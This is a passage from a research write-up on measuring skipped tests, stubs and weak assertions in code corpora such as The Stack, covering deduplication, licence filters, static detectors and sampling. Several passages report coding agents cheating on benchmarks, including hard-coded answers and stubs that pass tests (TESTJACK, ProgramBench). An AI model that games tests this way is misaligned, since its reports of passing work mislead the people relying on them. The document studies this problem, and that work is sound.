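Tu and colleagues keep half of each cluster, rounded up, rather than one file. In the first example, they would keep 101 of the 201 similar files, so 115 of the remaining 1,100 files (10.5%) would contain a skip. The same raw files can therefore give 17.9%, 10.5% or 1.5%, depending on how many similar files are kept.

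So far, the copies in a cluster have either all had a skip or all lacked one. A copy that differs from the original only by the skip is a harder case.

Take a test file of 500 tokens. It has 496 5-grams, assuming none repeats. Someone adds `@pytest.mark.skip` above a test in the middle of the file, which inserts three tokens. This breaks the four 5-grams that spanned that point and creates seven new ones. The two versions still share 492, and 503 occur in at least one version, so

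J = 492 / 503 ≈ 0.978.

This is far above 0.7, so the two versions end up in the same cluster and only one remains. The other ways of weakening a test have a similar effect. Replacing the expected value `2` with three words, in the style of `is not None`, gives a similarity of 0.976, and changing it from 2 to 1 gives 0.980. Bringing this file's similarity below 0.7 would take about 17 skip markers in separate places. One marker is enough only in files of 33 tokens or fewer.

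Near-duplicate removal therefore drops one copy from most pairs in which only one copy has a weakened test, and it keeps the copy from the repository with more GitHub stars. Suppose a popular library runs a test and 200 applications that copied the file skip it. The training set keeps only the library's version, so the skips aren't counted. If only the library skips the test, the skip stays in the training set.

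Popular projects may maintain their tests better, or they may have more skip markers because they support more platforms. A researcher could check by using the cluster numbers from Hugging Face to find clusters that contain both versions, then comparing the files that the training set kept with those it dropped.

These mixed clusters also partly make up for the lack of history in v3. If two files are identical except for a skip marker, someone added or removed it. The files don't show which, and the dates in v3 are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata, but a sample of such pairs would be a good place to look for weakened tests.

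### "Deduplicated" in different corpora

The definition of a near-duplicate has changed between versions of The Stack. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on an early BigCode model, the original pipeline for v1 compared sets of single tokens, which ignore order and repetition, with a threshold of 0.85. The lines `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` and `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 1` contain the same five distinct tokens, although one test is right and the other wrong. Their similarity is therefore 1 when single tokens are compared, but lower with 5-grams.

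Deduplication can remove most of the files in a corpus. In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) started with 485.8 million Python files from GitHub and kept 30.5 million (6.3%) after removing exact copies and near-duplicates. The remaining files held only 2.4% of the original tokens, so the removed files were longer on average.

Because the removed copies made up 94% of the original files, a count over all of those files almost entirely reflects the copies. If skips were equally common in the removed and kept files, removal would not change the share of files with skips. Otherwise, the share before removal would be close to the share among the removed files.

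*OpenCoder* has a much stricter definition of a near-duplicate than v3. Huang and colleagues use 16 bands of 128 numbers, and two files must match on all 128 numbers in at least one band. For the 500-token file, with J = 0.978, the formula above gives a 62% chance that the versions with and without the skip become candidates. In the other 38% of cases, both stay in the corpus. Tu and colleagues use 17 bands of 15 numbers and require a match on three bands for Python. Their method would miss this pair less than once in a million times.

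Some pipelines look for duplicate repositories instead of duplicate files. When Huang and colleagues did this with the same Python code, about 99 billion tokens remained, compared with 33 billion after file-level deduplication. Deduplicating by file afterwards would have removed another 68 billion of those tokens, so a "deduplicated" corpus can still consist mostly of repeated code.

Copying also varies by language. Tu and colleagues' rule removed 45.5% of Python files and 28.5% of Java files. Since it never removes more than half of a cluster, at least 91% of the Python files and at least 57% of the Java files must have had a near-duplicate. For this reason alone, a comparison of skipped tests in Python and Java could give different results before and after removing near-duplicates.

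The v3 dataset card labels its 99.3 TB figure "dedup" but does not define the term. For v2, Hugging Face told a user that removing near-duplicates from the full corpus produces the "dedup" version, and that the other filters then produce the training set. The v3 card describes its pipeline as similar to v2's, and its training set as the near-deduplicated corpus after further quality filtering. The 99.3 TB is therefore most likely the size after near-duplicate removal, with one file left per cluster, but before the quality filters.

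On this reading, near-duplicate removal cut about 13% of the bytes from v3, compared with 52% from v2 and 55% from v1. The drop isn't evidence that programmers copy less, because the v3 crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which kept many copies out of the corpus, and the pipeline checks for false matches. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a bug had made v2 discard more files than intended. A fall in the share of skipped tests between the "dedup" versions of v2 and v3 could come from any of these changes.

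The step from 99.3 TB to the 15.9 TB training set is much larger. It includes the quality filters and the caps on some languages, so most of the reduction in v3 is unrelated to near-duplicates.

### Which licences the total includes

A percentage for The Stack also depends on the dataset's licence rules. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues found no licence in the metadata of 96.93% of repositories, so they had to search the files.

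The v3 licence scanner opens only files whose names suggest a licence, such as `LICENSE`, `COPYING` or `README`. Each licence it finds then covers all files in the same directory and the directories below it. Suppose a project contains a copy of someone else's parser:

```
project/
  LICENSE                  MIT
  tests/test_median.py
  third_party/parser/
    COPYING                GPL
    tests/test_parser.py
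```

`test_median.py` stays in the corpus because it is covered only by the MIT licence, which is permissive. `test_parser.py` is also covered by the GPL, a copyleft licence, so the pipeline leaves it out. One repository can lose some of its tests and keep others. If the developer had copied the parser without its `COPYING` file, the parser's tests would have stayed, even if a comment at the top of each one mentioned the GPL, because the scanner selects which files to check by name.

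v2 and v3 keep unlicensed files in their training data, but that doesn't mean the code is free to use. Without a licence, the public has no general right to reuse it. Lozhkov and colleagues left out copyleft code because there was relatively little of it and they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about language models.

v3 labels each file as permissive or unlicensed, so it is easy to compare the two groups. If 4% of test functions in permissive code have a skip and 2% in unlicensed code do, the overall share depends heavily on how much unlicensed code the corpus includes. A study that compares v1 with v3 should therefore report the permissive files separately, since v1 had no unlicensed ones.

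Nothing similar is possible for the restrictive licences, whose files are missing from both v3 releases. Let q be the share of all files that the licence rule excludes, and let s_kept and s_excluded be the shares of files with a skip in the two groups. Then the share before licence selection is

s_all = (1 − q) · s_kept + q · s_excluded.

v3 gives only s_kept. If that is 1.5% and q is 10%, s_all could be anywhere from 1.35%, if no excluded file has a skip, to 11.35%, if all of them do. The upper end is absurd, but the data in v3 can't rule it out. A researcher would have to download a sample of copyleft repositories and run the same detector on it. This matters for models whose developers did not apply the same licence rule, and much less for a model trained on The Stack alone.

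### Snapshots and commits

All the shares so far come from snapshots. Some developers also train models on commits together with the changes they made, where the weakening of a test is visible:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails since the rewrite")
 def test_median():
     assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The plus sign shows that the line was added, so the test had no such marker before. A diff also shows looser assertions, changed expected values and deleted tests, although someone still has to judge whether each change was legitimate.

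*Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of code models, describes a corpus of 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories. Each commit comes with its message, the change and the code as it stood before. After processing, the commits came to about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 6 trillion tokens in the pretraining corpus. ByteDance used them in a later phase of pretraining, after the model had trained on single files and web pages.

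For training, ByteDance turned each commit into a prediction task. The model receives the commit message, the project's README file, a list of its directories and the five most relevant files. It then predicts which files the developer changed, and how. If a developer wrote "fix the build" and skipped a failing test, the model learns to produce the skip in response to that message. This is much closer to what a coding agent does than predicting a skip marker in a finished file. A few such commits could therefore matter more for the conjecture than a larger number of markers in a snapshot, although that is a guess about how models generalize, which counting commits can't confirm.

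The StarCoder2 models were also trained on code changes, in the form of 19.5 billion tokens of pull requests, about 2% of the total for the largest model. Lozhkov and colleagues kept only pull requests that had been approved or merged, so the data lacks test-weakening changes that reviewers rejected. They also sampled a smaller proportion from repositories with many pull requests: 80% from repositories with one, 10% from those with 1,000, and no more than about 100 pull requests from any larger repository. A percentage calculated over these pull requests therefore gives small projects more weight than they have on GitHub. Counting skips only in v2's source files misses this part of the training data, and v3 has no pull requests.

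Percentages for commits need their own unit and total. The percentage of all commits that add a test skip will be tiny because most commits don't touch tests. The percentage of test-changing commits that add one is more informative. Counting changes to individual test functions is better still, since one commit can edit dozens of tests.

These shares can't be converted directly into the share in a snapshot, because a snapshot also depends on how long skips last. If developers skip 100 tests a year and each test stays skipped for two years on average, a snapshot will show about 200 skipped tests. If they skipped tests at the same rate but fixed them after six months, it would show only about 50. Kim and colleagues' finding that 41% of disabled tests never ran again suggests that many of the skips in a snapshot are old. In a commit corpus, the addition of a skip appears once, whether the skip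 lasted a day or ten years.

ByteDance's commits also come only from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The v3 crawl covered about 1,600 times as many repositories, most of them far less active. Projects that meet ByteDance's criteria probably run their tests automatically and review changes, so their developers may have more reason to add a skip marker than a student who can ignore a failing test.

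A researcher can combine the two kinds of data. v3 lists the path and exact commit of every repository, which is enough to find its history on GitHub if the repository still exists. For a random sample of skipped tests in v3, the researcher could find the commit that added each skip marker and check whether the test had previously run without one. This would estimate how many skipped tests in the snapshot are weakened tests and require the history of only a few hundred files.

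## Detecting the patterns without running the code

A static detector searches source code for patterns without running it. Running the tests would reveal more, but that requires installing the right versions of each project's dependencies. In *Evaluating LLM's Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells*, Santana, Santos Junior and colleagues (2025) needed projects whose tests would run under a coverage tool. They started with 248 Python and 66 Java projects and ended up with 15 and 13. Most repositories in The Stack are probably in worse condition.

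### From a file to its test functions

A detector picks out the test files, parses them, finds the test functions and applies a rule for each pattern.

The easiest clue to check when looking for test files is the path. By default, pytest looks for files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, and many JavaScript projects keep their tests in directories called `__tests__`. Wang and colleagues checked 100 random Python files with "test" in their names. All 100 related to testing, although four held only helper code. File names therefore have high precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, the share of true cases that a detector flags, because it contained no files without "test" in their names.

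Recall probably varies by language. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 repositories for test-like file and directory names and found tests in 141. Most of these projects are in Rust, Go, C or C++. Rust programmers usually put unit tests in the same file as the code, so some of the other 59 may have tests that the search missed.

Imports are a stronger clue than file names, which can mislead in Java when used alone. *On the Distribution of "Simple Stupid Bugs" in Unit Test Files* therefore counts a Java file as a test file only if it imports JUnit and contains at least one method that has the `@Test` annotation or a name starting with `test`. JavaScript detectors have to rely more on the file path, since the framework Jest makes its functions available without an import.

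Parsing turns the text into a syntax tree, in which every function, decorator and call is a separate node. Python's own parser rejects a whole file if it finds one syntax error, and in current versions a Python 2 line such as `print "done"` is an error. The parsing library tree-sitter builds a tree around the faulty part, so a detector can still count the tests in the rest of the file. A study should report how many files it failed to parse, because old code fails more often and may also have more forgotten skips.

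The detector has to find test functions by the same rules as the test framework. Besides functions whose names match its naming pattern, pytest collects the test methods of any class derived from `TestCase` in unittest, Python's built-in framework. People don't always follow the framework's rules when they label tests. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, one of the cases that PyNose missed was a function whose name began with an underscore, which the human raters counted as a test even though unittest doesn't run such functions by default.

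### Text search, syntax trees and data flow

The simplest detector searches the text for a string such as `pytest.mark.skip`. It is fast and needs no parser, but it matches mentions in comments, documentation and string literals, and it can't identify which function a marker belongs to. It also misses `@mark.skip` in a file that begins with `from pytest import mark`.

Text patterns that work well on prose can be much less accurate on code. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used one such pattern to find email addresses in ten corpora and checked 100 random matches from each. In the web corpus C4, 99% were real addresses, compared with 53% in The Stack.

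A syntax-tree rule can require that a skip marker is a decorator on a test function, which rules out comments and strings. Semgrep, a code search tool, lets users write such rules as code with blanks. For example, `self.assertEqual($X, $X)` matches any call whose two arguments are the same expression, even if the call runs over several lines. It does not match this test:

```python
def test_median():
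    result = median([3, 1, 2])
    expected = median([3, 1, 2])
    self_check = result == expected
    assert self_check
```

The assertion compares `median` with itself, so it passes for almost any broken version. Finding this takes data-flow analysis, which follows each value from where the program computes it to where the program uses it.

Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied a less obvious version of this problem in an air traffic control simulator. One test checks the width of the oval that a waiting aircraft flies. When an artificial bug lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the oval became 24% narrower. The test allows a 6% error, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed. After Canedo based the expected width on the published flying procedure, the tests caught 8 more of 46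 artificial bugs. Canedo reviewed the rules of tsDetect (a detector of test smells in Java), RTj, SonarQube and two JavaScript rule sets, and found none that checks where an expected value comes from.

Data-flow analysis can find such tests, but it can't determine how much they matter. Canedo repaired six cases, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 additional bugs that the tests then caught. Picking out those two required reading each test. (All the measurements come from one system, whose code and tests Canedo wrote.)

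The three methods also differ in cost. Suppose a corpus has a billion files and a researcher has 224 processors, as Elazar and colleagues did. The times per file here are guesses, but the differences between the methods are realistic:

| Method | Assumed time per file | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.1 milliseconds | 7 minutes |
| Syntax-tree matching | 5 milliseconds | 6 hours |
| Data-flow analysis | 1 second | 52 days |

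Reading a billion files from disk would take longer than seven minutes, so text search saves less time than the table indicates. Syntax-tree matching is fast enough to run on the whole corpus. Data-flow analysis is practical for a sample, or for files that a faster method has already selected, although in the second case it can't find patterns in files that the faster method missed.

### Phrase indexes and corpus search

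With an n-gram index, a program can count a phrase without rereading the corpus. The index in *Infini-gram* (2024) is a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of `@pytest.mark.skip` are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to count them.

The index takes 7 bytes per token and can stay on disk. Its developers built it for four corpora with about 5 trillion tokens in total, but The Stack is not among them. At the same rate, an index would take about 34 TB for the v3 training set and about 1.4 TB for the v1 training set, which has roughly 200 billion tokens.

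With such an index, a researcher could divide the number of skip markers by the number of times `def test_` occurs. The result would be rough, because one marker can skip a whole class and some matches are in strings. Depending on how the index splits words into tokens, a search for `skip` may also count `skipif`. A bigger limitation is that an index can't count patterns defined by missing text, such as a test without an assertion.

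*What's In My Big Data?* offers two functions, search and count. The search function uses an index that lists the documents containing each word. Elazar and colleagues used it to look for leaked benchmark questions in four corpora, not including The Stack. The count function applies a small program to every document and adds up the results. They ran it on a copy of The Stack with 544,750,672 documents (7.8 TB) and found, among other things, 1,350 empty documents and a JSON file with 26 million tokens. The count function is more useful for measuring test-weakening patterns because the small program could be a syntax-tree detector.

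### Published rules

Researchers have already written rules to detect most of the patterns that occur in tests. tsDetect covers Java tests that use JUnit, and PyNose covers Python tests. A third set of rules comes from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild a program from its behaviour. Yang and colleagues had an agent write the benchmark's 248,853 tests and used a linter (a program that checks code against a list of rules) to flag weak ones for revision.

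| Pattern | tsDetect | PyNose | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Test | no executable statement | no executable statement | only `pass` |
| Ignored Test | `@Ignore` on a method or class | `@unittest.skip` | no rule |
| Unknown Test (no assertion) | no assertion and no expected exception in the annotation | no assertion | no `assert` |
| Redundant Assertion | expected and actual values are the same expression | the same, or a constant as in `assertTrue(True)` | `assert True` or `assert X or True` |
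| Exception Handling | any `throw` or `catch` | any `try`/`except` or `raise` | an `except` block with `pass` |

None of the three has a rule for stub implementations in ordinary code.

ProgramBench's linter has 21 rules, some stricter than anything in the two older tools. It flags a test whose only assertion is that the program exited without an error, and a test that searches the output for a string of fewer than 15 characters. It also flags assertions that might never run, such as those inside a loop over a list when nothing checks that the list has any entries.

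Yang and colleagues combined the linter with two runs of each test, one on the original program and one on a dummy. The average share of tests that the dummy passed fell from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four AI models also had pass rates 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the resulting tests than on tests written without these checks. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the linter from that of the runs.

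Some of these rules would produce false matches on a corpus of human code, because Yang and colleagues wrote them for tests of command-line programs. For example, `assert "id" in row` looks like a search for a short string, but it checks for a key if `row` is a dictionary, and the syntax tree doesn't show the type of `row`.

### Rules for three languages

Each of these rules needs only the syntax tree of a single file. All of them can fail in both directions.

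| Pattern | Rule | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python: skipped test | decorator named `skip`, `skipif` or `xfail` on a test, or one of these markers in `pytestmark` | a project's own `@skip` decorator with another meaning | `@needs_gpu`, if another file defines it as a skip marker |
| Python: stub | body is only `pass`, `...` or `raise NotImplementedError` | an `@overload` declaration, which only describes types | `return 2` |
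| Python: weak assertion | test has no `assert`, `self.assert...` or `pytest.raises` | a helper in another file makes the assertions | `assert (x == 2, "wrong")` |
| Java: skipped test | `@Ignore` or `@Disabled` in a test file | `@Ignore` from the database library Room, which excludes a field from storage | `assumeTrue(false)` at the start of a test |
| Java: stub | method only throws `UnsupportedOperationException` | `add` in a list that must never change | `return null` |
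| Java: weak assertion | test has no call starting with `assert`, no `fail` and no expected exception | `verify(mailer).send()`, which fails if the call never happened | `assertTrue(true)` |
| JavaScript: skipped test | `it.skip`, `test.skip`, `describe.skip`, `xit` or `xdescribe` | `test.skip(4)`, if `test` is a data stream | `it.only` on one test, which switches off the others in the file |
| JavaScript: stub | empty body, or only `throw new Error("not implemented")` | `() => {}` as a callback that should do nothing | `return Promise.resolve()` |
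| JavaScript: weak assertion | test has no call to `expect` or `assert` | `result.should.equal(2)` | `expect(median(list))` with nothing after it |

Adding rules can fix many of these errors. For example, a detector can look for `it.only` or check which library `@Ignore` comes from. Errors that involve another file are harder to fix.

### One file through the rules

Suppose the detector comes to a file called `tests/test_stats.py`:

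```python
import unittest
import pytest
from checks import check_order
from stats import mean, median, read_cases

EXAMPLE = "@pytest.mark.skip"

@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails since the rewrite")
def test_median():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2

def test_exists():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) is not None

def test_order():
    check_order(median)

def test_cases():
    for values, expected in read_cases("cases.csv"):
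        assert median(values) == expected

class MeanTest(unittest.TestCase):
    def test_mean(self):
        try:
            self.assertEqual(mean([1, 2, 3]), 2)
        except Exception:
            pass
```

The path and the imports both identify it as a test file, and the syntax tree contains five test functions. A text search for `pytest.mark.skip` finds two matches, one of which is the string in `EXAMPLE`. The syntax-tree rule finds only the real marker.

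| Test | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| `test_median` | skip marker, stated reason "failure" | nothing |
| `test_exists` | existence check only | nothing, if the guide counts this as weak for `median` |
| `test_order` | no assertion | whether `check_order` contains one |
| `test_cases` | all assertions in a loop | whether `cases.csv` has any rows |
| `test_mean` | swallowed exception | nothing |

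The file has three skipped or weak tests if `check_order` makes assertions and `cases.csv` has rows, and five if neither is true. The file alone doesn't show whether either condition holds.

PyNose would examine only `test_mean`, because it looks for classes derived from unittest's `TestCase`. It would miss the skip marker in the same file because its rules don't cover pytest's markers. Wang and colleagues chose unittest because it comes with Python and resembles JUnit, for which earlier researchers had defined most of the smells. Paul, Akanda and colleagues (2024), in *xNose*, similarly covered only the xUnit framework for C#. tsDetect's rule for ignored tests checks for `@Ignore`, the annotation in JUnit 4, but not `@Disabled`, which replaced it in JUnit 5. If the rule were applied unchanged to The Stack, skipped tests would appear to become rarer as projects moved to JUnit 5.

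The rest of the repository would resolve some of the uncertainty. In v3, each row of the training set is one project, so a detector can look for `checks.py` and check whether `check_order` contains an assertion. But the pipeline may have removed that file as a near-duplicate or as poor training material, and a data file such as `cases.csv` is even less likely to be in the dataset. Code outside the test file, such as pytest's `conftest.py`, may also skip tests, and a detector that looks at one file at a time can't find those skips.

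A language model given one file at a time has the same gaps. It may therefore be reasonable to count what is visible in the training text when assessing the conjecture about what models learn from such code, and to use the repository only to estimate how many tests really check nothing.

### Published accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested PyNose on 37 test files from eight projects, which three of them had labeled by hand. The results for the relevant smells were:

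| Smell | Test classes with the smell | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Empty Test | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Redundant Assertion | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Exception Handling | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Unknown Test | 10 | 83.3% | 100% |
| All 18 smells, weighted | | 94.0% | 95.8% |

The perfect scores are based on very few cases. If PyNose found only half of all ignored tests, it would still have a one in eight chance of finding all three in this sample. Both false alarms for Unknown Test were tests that used pytest assertions, which PyNose doesn't recognise. Such false alarms would be far more common in a corpus where many projects use pytest.

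Researchers report similar accuracy for other tools. Santana and colleagues cite a precision of 85–100% and a recall of 90–100% for tsDetect, depending on the smell. Paul and colleagues report an average precision of 96.97% and an average recall of 96.03% for xNose.

These figures measure how well a tool follows its own definitions. PyNose's raters labeled the files with the same smell definitions that the tool implements. If the tool flags a test for Exception Handling because it catches an exception and then checks the error message, the flag counts as correct, even though the test is strict. The same rule would be less precise at detecting weak tests, but none of these evaluations measured that.

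An accurate tool can also produce strange results. In *On the Distribution of "Simple Stupid Bugs" in Unit Test Files*, the 1,064 files with smells had an average of 15.41 of the 16 smells, and every smell occurred in more than 80% of test files. That would mean nearly all the files contained an empty test, an ignored test and a redundant assertion. Santana and colleagues used the same tool on 13 Java projects with 2,276 test cases and had only 8 empty tests and 40 ignored tests to repair. The difference is so large that the first study's figures may come from a misreading of the tool's output, which could have been checked by opening twenty flagged files.

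### Disagreement about definitions

Different tools use the same name for different patterns. PyNose and tsDetect flag any test that catches an exception, whereas ProgramBench flags one only if it then ignores the exception. Where earlier papers had conflicting rules for a smell, Wang and colleagues chose one partly because it was recent and partly because it was easy to implement.

Sometimes a rule flags the better test. Canedo discusses a published rule that the expected value in an assertion should be a constant or a reference to one, not a value the test computes. This rule would flag the repaired test in the flight simulator, because that test computes the expected width from the published procedure.

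Some of the disagreement may come from different purposes. According to Aljedaani and colleagues, one early Java tool deliberately favours recall and produces a long list for someone to review by hand. This suits a developer looking for problems in one project, but not a count that nobody will review.

PyNose and xNose also reuse the rules and thresholds of earlier papers where possible. This makes results comparable across languages, even if the rules are debatable.

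The disagreement affects corpus counts of some patterns more than others. Two carefully written detectors should find nearly the same number of skip markers, because pytest defines what a skip marker does. Their counts of weak assertions can differ more, because no framework defines when an assertion is too weak. A study can publish its exact rules and a separate count for each, so that readers who reject one rule can still use the other counts.

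### Rotten green tests

Static detection cannot reliably find rotten green tests, which pass but contain an assertion that never runs. In one Apache Flink test, all the assertions are inside an `if` block whose condition is always false. The syntax tree shows the assertions and the condition, but not the condition's value at runtime.

RTj, the tool by Martinez and colleagues, combines static analysis with a test run. It builds a syntax tree of the project and finds the methods with JUnit's `@Test` annotation. It then runs them in a modified copy of the project that records how often each line executes. For each passing test, it checks which of the test's assertions, helper calls and return statements ran.

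Martinez and colleagues applied RTj to 67 Java projects on GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars and 100 forks. They found 427 rotten tests in 26 of the projects:

| Category | What happens | Tests | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | the assertion is in a branch that the run doesn't take | 253 | 18 |
| Fully rotten | the assertion doesn't run for some other reason, such as an empty list | 110 | 16 |
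| Skip | the test returns before its assertions | 48 | 6 |
| Missed fail | the developer wrote `assertTrue(false)` instead of `fail()` | 16 | 6 |

The last category doesn't weaken a test, and RTj flags it without checking whether the line ran, so 411 is the better total for tests with a missing check. A quarter of the rotten tests came from a single project, OptaPlanner. The paper doesn't give the total number of tests, so the counts can't be turned into a percentage.

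Some cases require judgment even when the code is run. A test in the StreamEx library has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions. Only one set can run at a time, but nothing is wrong with the test. RTj recognises such cases because both branches contain assertions, and gives them a separate label.

A static rule can approximate some of these categories. ProgramBench's linter flags a test if it has assertions in an `if` block with no `else`, or only in an unguarded loop. This rule would catch the pattern in the Flink test, but it would also flag many tests whose assertions run every time. Identifying which assertions were skipped requires running the tests.

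RTj took between 1 and 20 minutes per project. At one minute each, the 173 million repositories in v3 would take one machine about 329 years, even if they all had working tests. A more realistic plan is to run RTj on a few hundred projects and compare the results with those of the static rules. This would show how many rotten tests the rules miss in projects that still run, though the rate may differ in abandoned projects.

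### Language models as labelers

A language model can assess properties that are hard to write into a rule, such as whether `is not None` is a sufficient check for a particular function. It can also sort the stated reasons for skipping tests into categories.

Santana and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3 70B on this kind of work. For each smell, they collected tests that PyNose or tsDetect had flagged and an equal number that it had not. The model received the definition of the smell and the code, and had to answer yes or no. The detection rates for four smells, from the weakest model to the strongest, were:

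| Smell | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored Test | 100% | 54–61% |
| Empty Test | 50–100% | 69–100% |
| Redundant Assertion | 25–67% | 37–59% |
| Unknown Test | 22–33% | 25–58% |

The models did worst on Unknown Test, which a short syntax-tree rule handles well. These figures are most likely recall, although the paper calls them both detection rates and accuracy. Some of the rates for other smells are below 5%, and an accuracy that low on a balanced sample would mean the model was wrong about nearly everything. The headline accuracy of 74.35% for Gemini in Python is the plain average of its rates for the 17 smells. On the smaller samples used to choose a Python prompt, precision was 75–83%.

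The comparison also treats the older tools' results as always correct. If PyNose misses a pytest assertion and flags the test, a model that detects the assertion is marked wrong. PyNose's precision for this smell is 83%, so such cases probably explain only a small part of the low rates.

*Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) found a similar split between easy and hard cases in ordinary code. Patterns visible in the syntax were easier to detect than those that require understanding the surrounding code. Three of four models found overly large classes with a precision of 80–95%, while GPT-5 mini reached 50%. On subclasses that ignore most of what they inherit, all four had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) below 0.40. All the models in these two studies are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which would probably do better on both.

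Better models don't help if the definition is unclear. While developing ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues asked nine judges (three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) whether coding agents had cheated. Across 786 tasks, the judges reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.57, which is moderate agreement. Depending on the agent, they disagreed on 16–57% of tasks. They mainly disagreed about whether reading the source code of third-party libraries on the same machine was cheating or normal research. Human annotators might split over a weak assertion in much the same way.

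*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses new tests to check a model's suspicions about solutions that coding agents submitted to benchmarks and that passed all the existing tests. One agent looks for problems such as hard-coded answers and stubs, and writes a test for each suspicion. The test counts only if a known correct solution passes it, the suspect solution fails it, and a second agent agrees that the task required the behaviour. The system rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%).

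This kind of proof requires a correct solution and a working environment, which most files in The Stack lack. A corpus study would instead have to check a model's labels against human ones. It could give the model the labeling guide and ask for each label separately, along with the line of code that supports it. The sample should include tests that the rules did not flag, so that the model can find cases the rules missed as well as correct their false positives.

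## Sampling files and correcting for detector errors

A detector's count can be misleading because the repositories it ran on are unusual or because the detector makes mistakes. Random sampling addresses the first problem, and human labels make it possible to correct for the second. For example, to estimate the share of Python test functions in the v3 training set that have a weak assertion, a researcher randomly samples repositories, runs a detector on their test files, has people label some of the flagged and unflagged tests, and uses those labels to correct the detector's count. The counts and error rates in this example are invented.

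Sampling repositories is strictly necessary only if the detector is too slow to run on the whole corpus, but people can label only a sample in either case.

### The sampling frame

The sampling frame, the list from which a researcher draws a sample, is the training set's 173 million rows, one per repository. Each row gives the repository's stars, forks, and number of commits and files, along with the path, language and size of every file. The researcher can therefore group repositories before reading any code.

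An estimate applies only to the files in the sampling frame. Hugging Face built its crawl list from every repository in a public log of GitHub events and every GitHub repository listed by Software Heritage as of May 2025. The list leaves out private repositories, so an estimate based on it doesn't cover most of the tests companies write for their own products.

The training set keeps one file per near-duplicate cluster, so each test function belongs to exactly one repository. In the full corpus, a file with identical copies in 200 repositories has 200 chances of entering the sample, so the researcher has to divide its weight by 200.

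### Why the first shards are not a random sample

Large datasets are split into many files, called shards. The easiest way to get some repositories is to read the first shard, as Hugging Face's sample code does to show how to load the metadata. This is fine for trying out a detector, but as a sample it excludes the repositories in all other shards. If the order of the rows is related to how people test, no later weighting can correct for this.

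The dataset card doesn't document the row order. The first ten repositories in the preview of the training set include two portfolios, a navigation-bar exercise and a calculator, and none has more than 15 files. Their ID numbers aren't in order, so the rows aren't sorted by age. These projects may be typical of GitHub, or the pipeline may have written small repositories first. If it did, the first shards would contain few tests, mostly from beginners.

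Drawing a random sample takes little extra work. The researcher can join each repository's ID to a fixed seed, hash the result, scale the hash to a number between 0 and 1, and keep the repository if that number is below the probability chosen for that repository. Anyone who repeats this with the same seed gets the same sample.

If the sample must have a fixed size, a program can use the method in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). They use it at Pinterest to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. Each item has a weight w, and a higher weight makes it more likely to be sampled. For each item, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w, then keeps the items with the smallest results. This takes only one pass through the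 list.

### Strata and weights

A stratum is a group from which the researcher draws a separate sample. Grouping by language makes sense because each language needs its own detector. Grouping by repository size and stars is useful because large or popular projects may test differently, and a simple random sample would include few of them. Grouping by whether a repository has tests lets the researcher avoid drawing most of the sample from repositories that have none.

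The example has two strata of repositories with Python test files, which the researcher identifies by their paths:

| | Few stars | Many stars |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories in the frame | 4,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Repositories drawn | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability of selection | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Test functions in the drawn repositories | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Flagged test functions | 360 (1.8%) | 8,280 (4.14%) |

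A simple random sample of 4,000 repositories would have included only about 190 with many stars. (A third stratum should hold repositories without test-like paths, because the path rule can miss tests. The example assumes that a check of this stratum found none.)

The raw share of flagged tests is 8,640 of 220,000, or 3.9%. This is too high for the corpus as a whole because the researcher deliberately drew too many popular repositories. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed the standard remedy, which is to divide each observation by its probability of selection:

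estimated total = Σ yₖ / πₖ

Here yₖ is the number of flagged tests in repository k, πₖ is the probability that repository k enters the sample, and the sum runs over the sampled repositories. Each repository with few stars counts 2,000 times and each one with many stars counts 100 times. The estimated number of flagged tests is 360 × 2,000 + 8,280 × 100 = 1,548,000. The same calculation for all tests gives 60 million, so an estimated 2.58% of tests are flagged.

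The formula works for any probabilities as long as they are known and none is zero. But unequal probabilities can reduce precision. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other. If the two regions have similar averages and variation, a survey of 1,000 people from each region, 2,000 people in all, estimates the national average about as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,471. The researcher may accept such a loss to compare popular projects with the rest.

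### Tests in the same repository

Tests from one repository tend to resemble each other because the same people wrote them. Twenty tests from one repository therefore give less information than one test from each of twenty repositories.

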